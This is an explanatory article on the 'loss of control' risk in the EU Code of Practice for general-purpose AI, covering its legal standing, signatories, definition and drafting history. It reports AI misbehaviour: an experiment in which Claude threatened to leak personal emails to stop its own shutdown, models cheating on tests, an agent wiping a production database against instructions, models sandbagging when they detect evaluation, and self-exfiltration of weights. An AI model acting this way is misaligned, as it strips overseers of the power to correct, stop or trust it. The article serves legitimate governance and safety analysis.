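# Loss of control as a named systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

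## What is the Code of Practice, and which companies does it apply to?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and put them on the European market. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published the final text on 10 July 2025. It gives those companies a way to meet their duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act states these duties briefly and in abstract terms, and the Code spells out procedures, documents and deadlines that a company can follow and show to a regulator.

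The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to assess four named risks for every such model they develop. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model makes attacks or accidents involving such materials easier to cause. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or switch off a model. Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation is the risk that a model distorts, through persuasion or deception, what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do. CBRN and cyber harms usually come from a person misusing the model, whereas loss of control mainly concerns the model's own behaviour.

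### Two classes of model

The AI Act treats AI models separately from the finished products, or "systems", that contain them. Article 3(63), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

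Every company that provides a general-purpose AI model (a "provider" in the Act) has four duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

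That upper class is called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so its scope depends on the definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which excludes dangers that less capable models pose equally. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that other firms build on it. The European Commission describes systemic risks more plainly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent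 impact.

Under Article 51, a model can be classed as posing systemic risk in two ways. The usual way is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the computation used in training passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

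Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires providers to report their own models within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. Since companies plan their training runs in advance, the two weeks can start well before the model is finished. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow a provider above the threshold to contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

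The 10^25 threshold does not move with the frontier of the field, as the definition does. The experts who wrote the safety chapter complained about this on the day the Code came out, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and by their own account had repeatedly told the Commission's AI Office so. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest it, explore criteria other than computing power, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission can change the figure under Article 51(3), but the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, on the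 European Commission's *Article 51* page, still had 10^25.

It is hard to say exactly which companies the upper class covers. In July 2025 the drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list, but none had appeared when the law firm Metaverse Law wrote its undated guide to the rules.

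### The four duties, and where the Code comes in

For providers of models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four duties to the paperwork above. The text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
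- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these arise from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not name loss of control or any other particular risk, so a provider reading it alone would have to work out which risks to assess. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which the AI Office encourages and facilitates and which outside parties help to write. It lists matters that a code should cover, including the identification of "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". This item is the legal basis for the Code's four named risks.

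Measure 2.1, in the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to identify systemic risks. A signatory first runs an open-ended search, in which it compiles the risks that could stem from its model, considers their nature and sources, and picks out those that are systemic. It then adds the four "specified systemic risks" of Appendix 1.4, which include loss of control. A company whose own search finds no sign of a loss-of-control problem must therefore still analyse that risk in the next stage. Signatories also agree to interpret any unclear wording in the appendix in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk.

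### Who wrote it

According to the European Commission, the AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024 to take part in drafting the Code, and held an opening plenary with nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September. The participants then split into four working groups for three rounds of drafting. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts. Malta's data protection regulator, in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), counted 13 of these experts and more than 1,000 contributing stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

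Nine of the experts put their names to the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Each chair had two vice-chairs.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to the paperwork requirements in Article 53 and are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. This chapter lists loss of control as a risk that companies must assess, so from here on "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless the text names another.

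### What signing does in law

The Code is voluntary and gives providers of models with systemic risk a recognised way to show that they have met the four duties in Article 55. Those duties bind every such provider, whether or not it has signed the Code.

Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body produces at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard gives providers a "presumption of conformity", as far as the standard covers their duties. In EU product law, this presumption means that authorities assume a product complies unless they can show otherwise. Relying on a code does not create the presumption, though summaries sometimes credit signatories with it.

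When the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators confirmed in recital 41 that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the EU, 2026). Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code, had written in its objectives a year earlier that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory could in principle follow the Code fully and still be found in breach of Article 55.

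The Omnibus also removed the Code's route to a stronger status. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Under the amended version, the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the formal approval procedure is gone. Recital 41 largely resolves this inconsistency by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), a provision about authorised representatives, but the legislators presumably meant Article 55(2).) The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that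 this Code is an adequate voluntary tool.

Signing the Code has some practical benefits, though they are more modest than a presumption of conformity. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on their adherence to the Code, which makes its questions easier to predict. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and wait for the Commission to assess them. It must also argue that its risk management satisfies Article 55 without an agreed template.

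### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The total has fallen since the first list, which had some 26 companies (Kroet, 2025).

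xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to satisfy the Commission on transparency and copyright by other means, but on loss of control it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Meta refused to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The article also reported criticism from the US administration, which accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. No leading Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories either; Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are all missing. Their absence is weaker evidence of a refusal than Meta's open statement, because a company may be missing from the list without having announced a decision.

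Some signatories very likely have no covered model, since the list has 22 names and the Code was drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would be covered. The safety chapter does not yet apply to those signatories. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

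### Timeline

Article 56(9) required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025. The final text came out about ten weeks late, roughly three weeks before the duties it was supposed to explain took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
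| 1 August 2025 | Commission confirms the Code as a compliance tool and names the first signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of Articles 53 and 55 take effect |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's enforcement powers begin |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of new models had to comply with the AI Act, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. It spent the year collecting information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2027 to adapt them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

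## What does the Code mean by "loss of control"?

The Code defines loss of control in two sentences of Appendix 1.4, which largely determine what behaviour signatories must look for. The first describes the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second lists eight possible sources of such risks, including deception and self-replication.

The first sentence describes an outcome. Directing a model means getting it to do what people ask and not do what they forbid. Modifying it means changing how it behaves, usually through further training. Shutting it down means stopping it from running. The drafters joined the three verbs with "or", so losing any one of these abilities is enough. For example, a company has a loss-of-control problem if it can switch its model off at any time but cannot train it to stop lying to testers.

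### The eight sources

The eight items in the second sentence are possible causes. They closely match entries in Appendix 1.3, a longer list of factors that can lead to any systemic risk. That appendix separates capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools, access and setting allow it to do).

| Source in the definition | Plain meaning, with an example | Counterpart in Appendix 1.3 |
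|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The model pursues something other than what people want. Told to make a program pass its tests, it rewrites the tests. | Propensity |
| Self-reasoning | The model can work out facts about itself and its situation, such as whether it is in a test. | Capability |
| Self-replication | The model copies itself to other computers, so that stopping the original no longer stops it. | Capability |
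| Self-improvement | The model raises its own abilities, for instance by retraining itself, and earlier test results go out of date. | Capability |
| Deception | The model leads people to believe false things. It reports a safety check that it skipped. | Capability and propensity |
| Resistance to goal modification | The model acts to keep its present goals. During retraining it pretends to have adopted new ones. | Propensity |
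| Power-seeking behaviour | The model gathers money, computing power or access rights that its task does not need. | Propensity |
| Autonomously creating or improving AI | The model designs and trains other AI models while nobody checks the work. | Capability |

None of the eight is necessary or sufficient for loss of control. People could lose control of a model for a reason not on the list, and a model that recognises tests, for example, may still follow every instruction.

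In practice, several sources of this risk tend to occur together. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's emails. The emails revealed that the company's leaders planned to shut the model down. Claude reasoned that it could not pursue its goal while offline, and it threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the leaders cancelled the shutdown. In the Code's terms, reasoning about its own situation is a capability, resorting to blackmail shows a propensity (misalignment with human intent), and the email access is an affordance. The Code's definition of loss of control includes no affordances, but Appendix 1.3 lists several that bear on it, including access to tools and computing power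 and the level of human oversight.

The glossary defines "deception" more broadly than everyday usage does. It covers model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", without requiring proof that the model intended to mislead. The definition expressly includes behaviour that evades oversight, such as a model detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing.

The drafters referred to "harmful" resistance to goal modification in Appendix 1.3 but left out "harmful" in the definition, which makes the definition broader. Providers deliberately train models to resist some attempts to change their aims, such as a user's attempt to persuade a model to help build a bomb. That resistance would not normally be considered a loss of control, so the wording in Appendix 1.3 is the better guide.

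### How it differs from the other three risks

The Code defines the other three risks in terms of "enabling" harm. Usually a person wants to cause the harm and the model helps, so the assessor asks how much further an attacker would get with the model than without it. The definition of loss of control does not contain the word "enabling" and does not require an attacker, so the assessor has to ask what the model itself might do, even when all its users mean well.

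Loss of control overlaps with other risks. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that it can also be intentional, with people helping to cause it. For example, someone might instruct an agent to copy itself across the internet and evade every attempt to stop it. Once nobody can stop the agent, the definition fits, whatever that person intended. Deception falls under harmful manipulation when it serves a campaign aimed at voters, and under loss of control when it misleads the people supervising the model.

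The other three definitions also include some measure of scale. Cyberattacks must be large-scale, and manipulation must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The CBRN definition refers to significantly lower barriers for attackers or significantly greater impact. The definition of loss of control includes no such qualifier. Read on its own, it would cover an AI office assistant that sends one more calendar invitation after its owner has told it to stop.

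The definition also doesn't identify the harm. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two views. Some researchers regard losing control of an AI as a harm in itself. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, like a car's brakes failing. The Code's phrase "risks from humans losing the ability" fits the second view better, since the risks come from the loss. A signatory therefore has to work out what could follow once people can no longer steer or stop the model.

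### Where the severity test comes from

The AI Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk" supply the missing measure of severity. Recital (i) of the Code makes these definitions the guide to any unclear wording in Appendix 1. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a loss of control that could not lead to harm is not a risk in the legal sense. Article 3(65) adds three conditions for a systemic risk: significant impact on the EU market, spread at scale, and a link to the most advanced models' capabilities. The office assistant's extra invitation does not meet the first condition. A loss of control would meet it if the same model ran the payment systems of thousands of firms and ignored instructions to stop in all of them.

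The link to the most advanced models is the hardest part to apply. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read the requirement that a risk be "specific" to those models' capabilities:

- A category of risk drops out altogether if older models pose it too, which would exclude a great deal.
- The level of risk has to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
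- The most advanced models need only have the relevant capability, even if weaker ones share it.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the middle reading prevails. For loss of control, that reading excludes ordinary unreliability that is just as common in older chatbots. It includes an agent's skill at copying itself or hiding its abilities from testers, if that skill grows with general capability. They also argue that "Union market" should cover fundamental rights as well as commerce. If they are right, losing control of a model that public authorities rely on could qualify as a systemic risk even if the commercial damage were small.

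Appendix 1.2 restates the elements of Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk and adds six "contributing" ones. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or its reach. It may materialise faster than people can respond, set off other risks, or be hard to reverse. A few events may also do disproportionate damage. Loss of control could have all six characteristics, which helps explain its place on the list, but a scenario doesn't need all six to count.

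This severity test leaves a lot of room for judgement, because none of these texts gives a figure for "significant". Recital (i) commits signatories to reading the Code in light of its purpose, so that it remains effective as AI develops, and this favours a wider reading. Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data, and directs signatories to consider where research and development are heading. A company could fairly draw the line in a different place from its competitor, but it still has to do the analysis before concluding that the risk from its model is low.

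### "Reliably", and which humans

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that on a literal reading, people already fail to direct models reliably. It cites models that cheat to get high scores on tests, and a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The database case arguably meets the first sentence of the Code's definition, even though people regained control without difficulty. The severity test keeps most such incidents from counting as systemic.

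It is less clear whether "reliably" covers plain incompetence. Gardhouse and colleagues recount another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude ran a small office vending machine. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. Claude did badly because its competence was uneven, whereas in the blackmail experiment it was competent enough but chose means that no reasonable user would have wanted. The drafters seem to have had a similar distinction in mind, since they list "lack of performance reliability" as a separate propensity in Appendix 1.3 but leave it out of the eight sources of loss of control.

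Still, people can lose control of a model that has no hidden goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, which includes AI that is merely unpredictable. Stix and colleagues likewise treat pure malfunctions, as well as misalignment, as a possible trigger. The Code's first sentence is compatible with this because it concerns what people can still do, without specifying why they might lose that ability.

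The Code also does not specify who the "humans" are. They could be the user, the business that deploys the model, the provider or humanity in general. If every user counted, each ignored instruction would be a loss of control. If only humanity as a whole counted, a model that escaped its developer would fall outside the definition as long as anyone could still shut it down. The most workable reading, though the text does not confirm it, is that "humans" means the people responsible for the model at the time, chiefly the provider and whoever operates it.

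### Models and agents

Most worries about loss of control concern agents, which are models combined with software that lets them use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. But the Code applies only to providers of models, and Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are "AI systems" under the Act.

The gap is narrower than it looks. Under recital (b), signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. The glossary also defines "model" broadly, so versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards count as versions of one model. A risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, as well as those in wide use.

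The Code does not cover agents that a provider could not have foreseen. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a real difficulty, since some risks arise only after someone has put the model into an agent with particular tools and a particular working environment. Article 55 does not bind a firm that builds such an agent on another company's model, and the model's provider may learn of the problem late.

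### Partial, brief and gradual loss

The definition does not require the loss to be total or permanent. Stix and colleagues also read the Code as not requiring irreversibility, and they propose three degrees of loss. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats. The Code contains no such figure, but the threshold for its severity test probably falls somewhere in the bounded range.

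Existing research gives signatories little help in finding that point. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate a cost. The least costly was estimated at about $30 billion, and four ended in human extinction. Researchers have described disasters in some detail, and the real incidents Stix and colleagues cite are small. The research largely lacks cases in between, where a company most needs to know whether a risk is systemic.

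Those in-between cases may well come first. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which grades incidents up to a fifth level where corrective measures no longer work, loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. Some of this could happen without a model misbehaving. Researchers speak of "passive" loss of control when people hand important decisions to AI, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The Code's first sentence is broad enough to include this. But most of the eight sources describe things a model does, and a signatory that looks only for those would miss its customers gradually handing over decisions.

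The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio, who also helped to write the Code, defines loss of control much more narrowly. Its 2025 edition, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which makes clear that a recoverable loss can count. Neither version covers the wiped database or a model that its developer can unplug but not retrain, although the Code's first sentence covers the latter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording because it limits emergency response to catastrophic cases. That is a good reason when planning a response to a disaster, but the Code's signatories have to look for risks before anything has gone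 wrong, so an earlier starting point makes sense for them.

### Open-weight models

Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. These providers cannot recall, change or switch off the downloaded copies, so the definition, taken literally, would cover every open-weight model from the day of its release.

The drafters probably did not intend open release to count as a loss of control. In Appendix 1.3 they list "release and distribution strategies", and how easily others can remove a model's safeguards, as sources of systemic risk, which suggests that open release can raise the risk without itself being a loss of control. Whoever runs a downloaded copy can normally direct it, retrain it and turn it off. Control is lost in the Code's sense when a copy stops responding to the person running it, or keeps running with nobody in charge.

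Releasing a model's weights openly makes such an event harder to handle because there is no central way to shut the model off. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also warns that detection is difficult when people can use and modify a model unmonitored. The provider has to consider this before publishing the weights, while it can still withhold them.

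### Five cases

An agent that ignores a stop command falls within the definition, which expressly mentions shutting a model down. If the operator can cut off the agent's access a minute later, the harm may be slight and the incident alone would not be systemic. But it is still evidence that the model has a propensity to ignore such commands. The same model may be running in many other products, and the provider has to consider how it would behave where stopping it is harder.

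**A model underperforms when tested.** This is also within scope if the model does worse because it has recognised the test. The glossary gives almost exactly this behaviour as an example of deception, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models are increasingly likely to identify evaluations and behave differently in them. Nobody has lost control at that point, but the provider may rely on the results and release the model with too few safeguards. A low score can also result from a flaw in the test, such as poor instructions or too few tools for the model.

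**Thieves steal a model.** On the better reading, theft alone is not loss of control. The provider has lost control of a copy, but the thieves can direct it, and the obvious danger is what they will do with it, which belongs under CBRN, cyber offence or manipulation. The Code treats theft mainly as a security matter. The answer changes if the model took part. A model that transfers its own weights out of secure storage is a clear case of loss of control. The glossary includes such transfers in its definition of exfiltration of weights, and it counts such a model among "insider threats", next to disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

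**A chatbot gives wrong advice.** This is not loss of control under the Code, though the text leaves room to argue otherwise. A chatbot that makes the same mistake with every user does "systematically produce false beliefs", so it might count as deceptive under the glossary. But deception is only a possible source of the risk, and here people can still correct the model or withdraw it. Older models also make such mistakes. Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale false information can be a systemic risk in its own right. Under the Code, a signatory would have to identify that risk through its open-ended search for other risks.

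**A model trains its successor with little human review.** The Code counts this as a loss-of-control risk even if neither model has misbehaved. Autonomously creating or improving AI models is one of the eight sources of the risk that the Code lists, and the glossary extends "AI models" to smaller ones that pose no systemic risk themselves. The company can still stop the process, so it has not yet lost control. But it may end up with a model whose training nobody understands well enough to correct, and any flaw the first model introduced could pass into every product built on the second. How serious this is depends on how much of the work people check, and the Code sets no minimum.

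## How did loss of control get onto the list, and how did its wording change?

Loss of control appeared in every published version of the Code, from the first draft in November 2024 to the final text in July 2025. During that time the drafters renamed the risk, went back to the old name, merged another risk into it and rewrote its description. Before the Code was drafted, EU legislators had included the concern in a recital of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how authorities read the law but create no duties of their own.

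### From the G7 to the AI Act

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, starting with major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, harm to public health and democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It notes that a model's autonomy and access to tools influence these risks. It also lists risks that international bodies had identified, including unintended problems of control, which it connects with alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

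The item on self-replication comes from the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 governments published in October 2023. The G7 code has no item on control and alignment. The recital's passage on those issues closely follows the Bletchley Declaration, which more than two dozen countries and the EU agreed to at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

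The recital does not use the phrase "loss of control", and it lists problems of control separately from self-replication. It also doesn't rank the risks, and its list is much longer than the Code's four, including discrimination and harm to privacy. The recital made loss of control an obvious candidate for the Code, but the drafters still had to decide which risks every provider would have to assess.

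### How the drafters worked

The AI Office received 427 submissions to a public consultation that closed in September 2024. The independent experts started work in October. Providers of general-purpose models also met at a dedicated workshop before the experts published anything, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

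Each draft then had a short comment period:

| Draft | Published | Comments closed | Survey replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No figure in the drafts |

The drafters published the second draft three weeks after comments on the first closed. They took longer over the third, which observers had expected in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text came out more than three months after the last comments.

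According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the roughly 1,000 stakeholders in the working groups and provider workshops included representatives of member states and observers from Europe and elsewhere. The chairs also met members of the AI Board and the European Parliament. Providers had another way to contribute through their own workshops. In March 2025, when the list of risks was already down to four, the chairs said they planned to invite civil society groups and downstream companies to additional workshops.

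None of these totals shows how many people commented on loss of control. Respondents could comment on it, since the form in Communia's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) had a separate section for the "taxonomy", the drafters' word for their classification of risks. But the drafters published only the number of replies, in their opening statements, so no change in the wording can be traced to a particular company or campaign group.

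### The four versions

The next table compares the versions. For the third draft, it gives the summary of the risk from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, drew mainly on the third draft but used its own wording.

| Version | Required risks | Name | Description | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
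| First draft | Six | Loss of control | "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | A separate risk |
| Second draft | Five | Loss of human oversight | "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI", with possible threats to public safety or other systemic risks | An example within this risk |
| Third draft | Four | Loss of control | Behaviour that could get round human oversight or pursue unintended objectives and cause large-scale harm (METR's summary) | Part of this risk, in METR's template |
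| Final text | Four | Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | One of eight possible sources |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described loss of control in a single short phrase that named no harm or cause. The other five required risks were cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the automated use of models for AI research and development. The concern about automated research was that it could greatly increase the pace of AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. That could happen even in a company whose staff could still stop every model they ran, which is a reason to treat it separately from loss of control.

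The causes missing from the first description already appeared elsewhere in the document, in lists of "dangerous" capabilities and propensities that could contribute to any systemic risk. Appendix 1.3 now contains similar lists. All eight causes in the final definition had some counterpart in the earlier lists, most in much the same words, though self-reasoning was still called "situational awareness". Much of the later redrafting consisted of moving these causes into the definition.

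The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added loss of oversight to loss of control, which brought in cases where people could still stop a model but could no longer follow what it was doing. It also added consequences, either a threat to public safety or the occurrence of another systemic risk. Its examples included a model that evades oversight, tends to "deceive", or can do AI research well enough to greatly accelerate the field.

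The second draft required signatories to define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identified, including a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. If automated research had stayed separate from loss of control, a company would have needed an unacceptable tier for each. Because the two were merged, it could arguably have set one for loss of human oversight that barely mentioned AI research.

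The drafters briefly explained their changes to the taxonomy but gave no reason for the new name or the merger. They wrote that they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves". The ability to automate AI research is a capability, so this may be why it stopped being a separate risk. The new name may have come from the AI Act, which requires "human oversight" of high-risk AI systems, but this is a guess.

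Smaller edits suggest that the drafters were uneasy about describing models in human terms. In December they put quotation marks around "deceive" in the phrase "tendency to deceive", which had appeared without them in November. They also replaced situational awareness with self-reasoning, defined as the ability to reason about and modify the environment, including the model's own implementation.

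The second draft may not fully show what the chairs and vice-chairs had decided. They warned that they had had little time since the first round of feedback, and that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet got to.

In the third draft, the drafters went back to "loss of control" and cut the list to its present four risks, according to Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from a company that hosts open AI models. They moved large-scale discrimination to a second list of risks that providers only need to consider.

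According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights organisation CDT, the drafters justified that move by writing that risks on the second list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law. There appears to be no published reason for restoring the name "loss of control". In a set of questions and answers, the drafters did cite research to support the concerns behind the list, though Hugging Face thought this research weak.

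METR's template indicates how a knowledgeable reader understood the category at this stage. It divided loss of control into "automated AI R&D" and "deceptive alignment", in which a model knows enough about its situation and is stealthy enough to undermine human control even while people monitor its outputs. The December merger had therefore lasted, but METR gave AI research its own unacceptable tier within loss of control, which removed the main practical drawback of merging the two.

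By then, the political climate had become more hostile to the Code. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, written in February 2025, reported that US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU laws as too onerous for American companies, and that one of the Code's experts expected growing pressure to dilute the AI Act. Loss of control still stayed on the required list. The drafts do not show whether this pressure influenced the removal of discrimination from the list.

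The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) broadens the second draft's definition in some respects and narrows it in others. The drafters dropped "powerful autonomous", so a model no longer has to act on its own to fall within the definition. They replaced a general inability to "oversee and control" with three specific abilities that people might lose, and added "reliably", so control that works only some of the time is not enough. They also removed the mention of public safety, which leaves severity to the AI Act's broader definition of systemic risk.

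The treatment of AI research became narrower. In the first two drafts, the danger was that automation would speed up the field. The final text refers to "autonomously" creating or improving AI and does not mention speed. If a company's researchers doubled their pace with AI tools but checked all the work themselves, the first draft's separate risk would have applied fairly clearly. The final definition would apply only if the company became less able to control its models. The change is a loss for anyone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous in itself.

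Again, there seems to be no published explanation of why the drafters chose the final wording.

### The drafters' criteria

In the first draft, the experts listed six risks and then asked participants which criteria should make a risk systemic. They published their own criteria only in the second draft, where they said they had used them to choose the list. Because the published criteria came after the list, there is some doubt about how much they shaped the choice and how much they justified it afterwards.

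The criteria fell into three groups. One restated the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and another concerned the nature of the harm, and both remain in Appendix 1.2 of the final Code. The appendix omits the third group, which the drafters called "practice-oriented". Its tests were whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether providers could assess it, and whether anyone had shown that assessment was possible. The drafters didn't publish a score for any risk, but loss of control can be checked against each of these tests.

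Loss of control meets the test of international recognition, though less clearly than the AI Act's recital might suggest. The drafters named four suitable frameworks as examples: one each from the G7, the UN and the OECD, and the interim International AI Safety Report. The G7 code covers self-replication and the training of other models, but not loss of control in general. The interim report treated loss of control as a risk in its own right, but noted that experts disagreed about how plausible it was. Bengio worked on both that report and the Code, so the report is not fully independent support.

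Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a summary of the organisation's work, lists a California law, a US Senate bill, the Code and several companies' policies that all refer to loss of control. Apollo nevertheless finds that policymakers lack a shared understanding of the term that they could act on.

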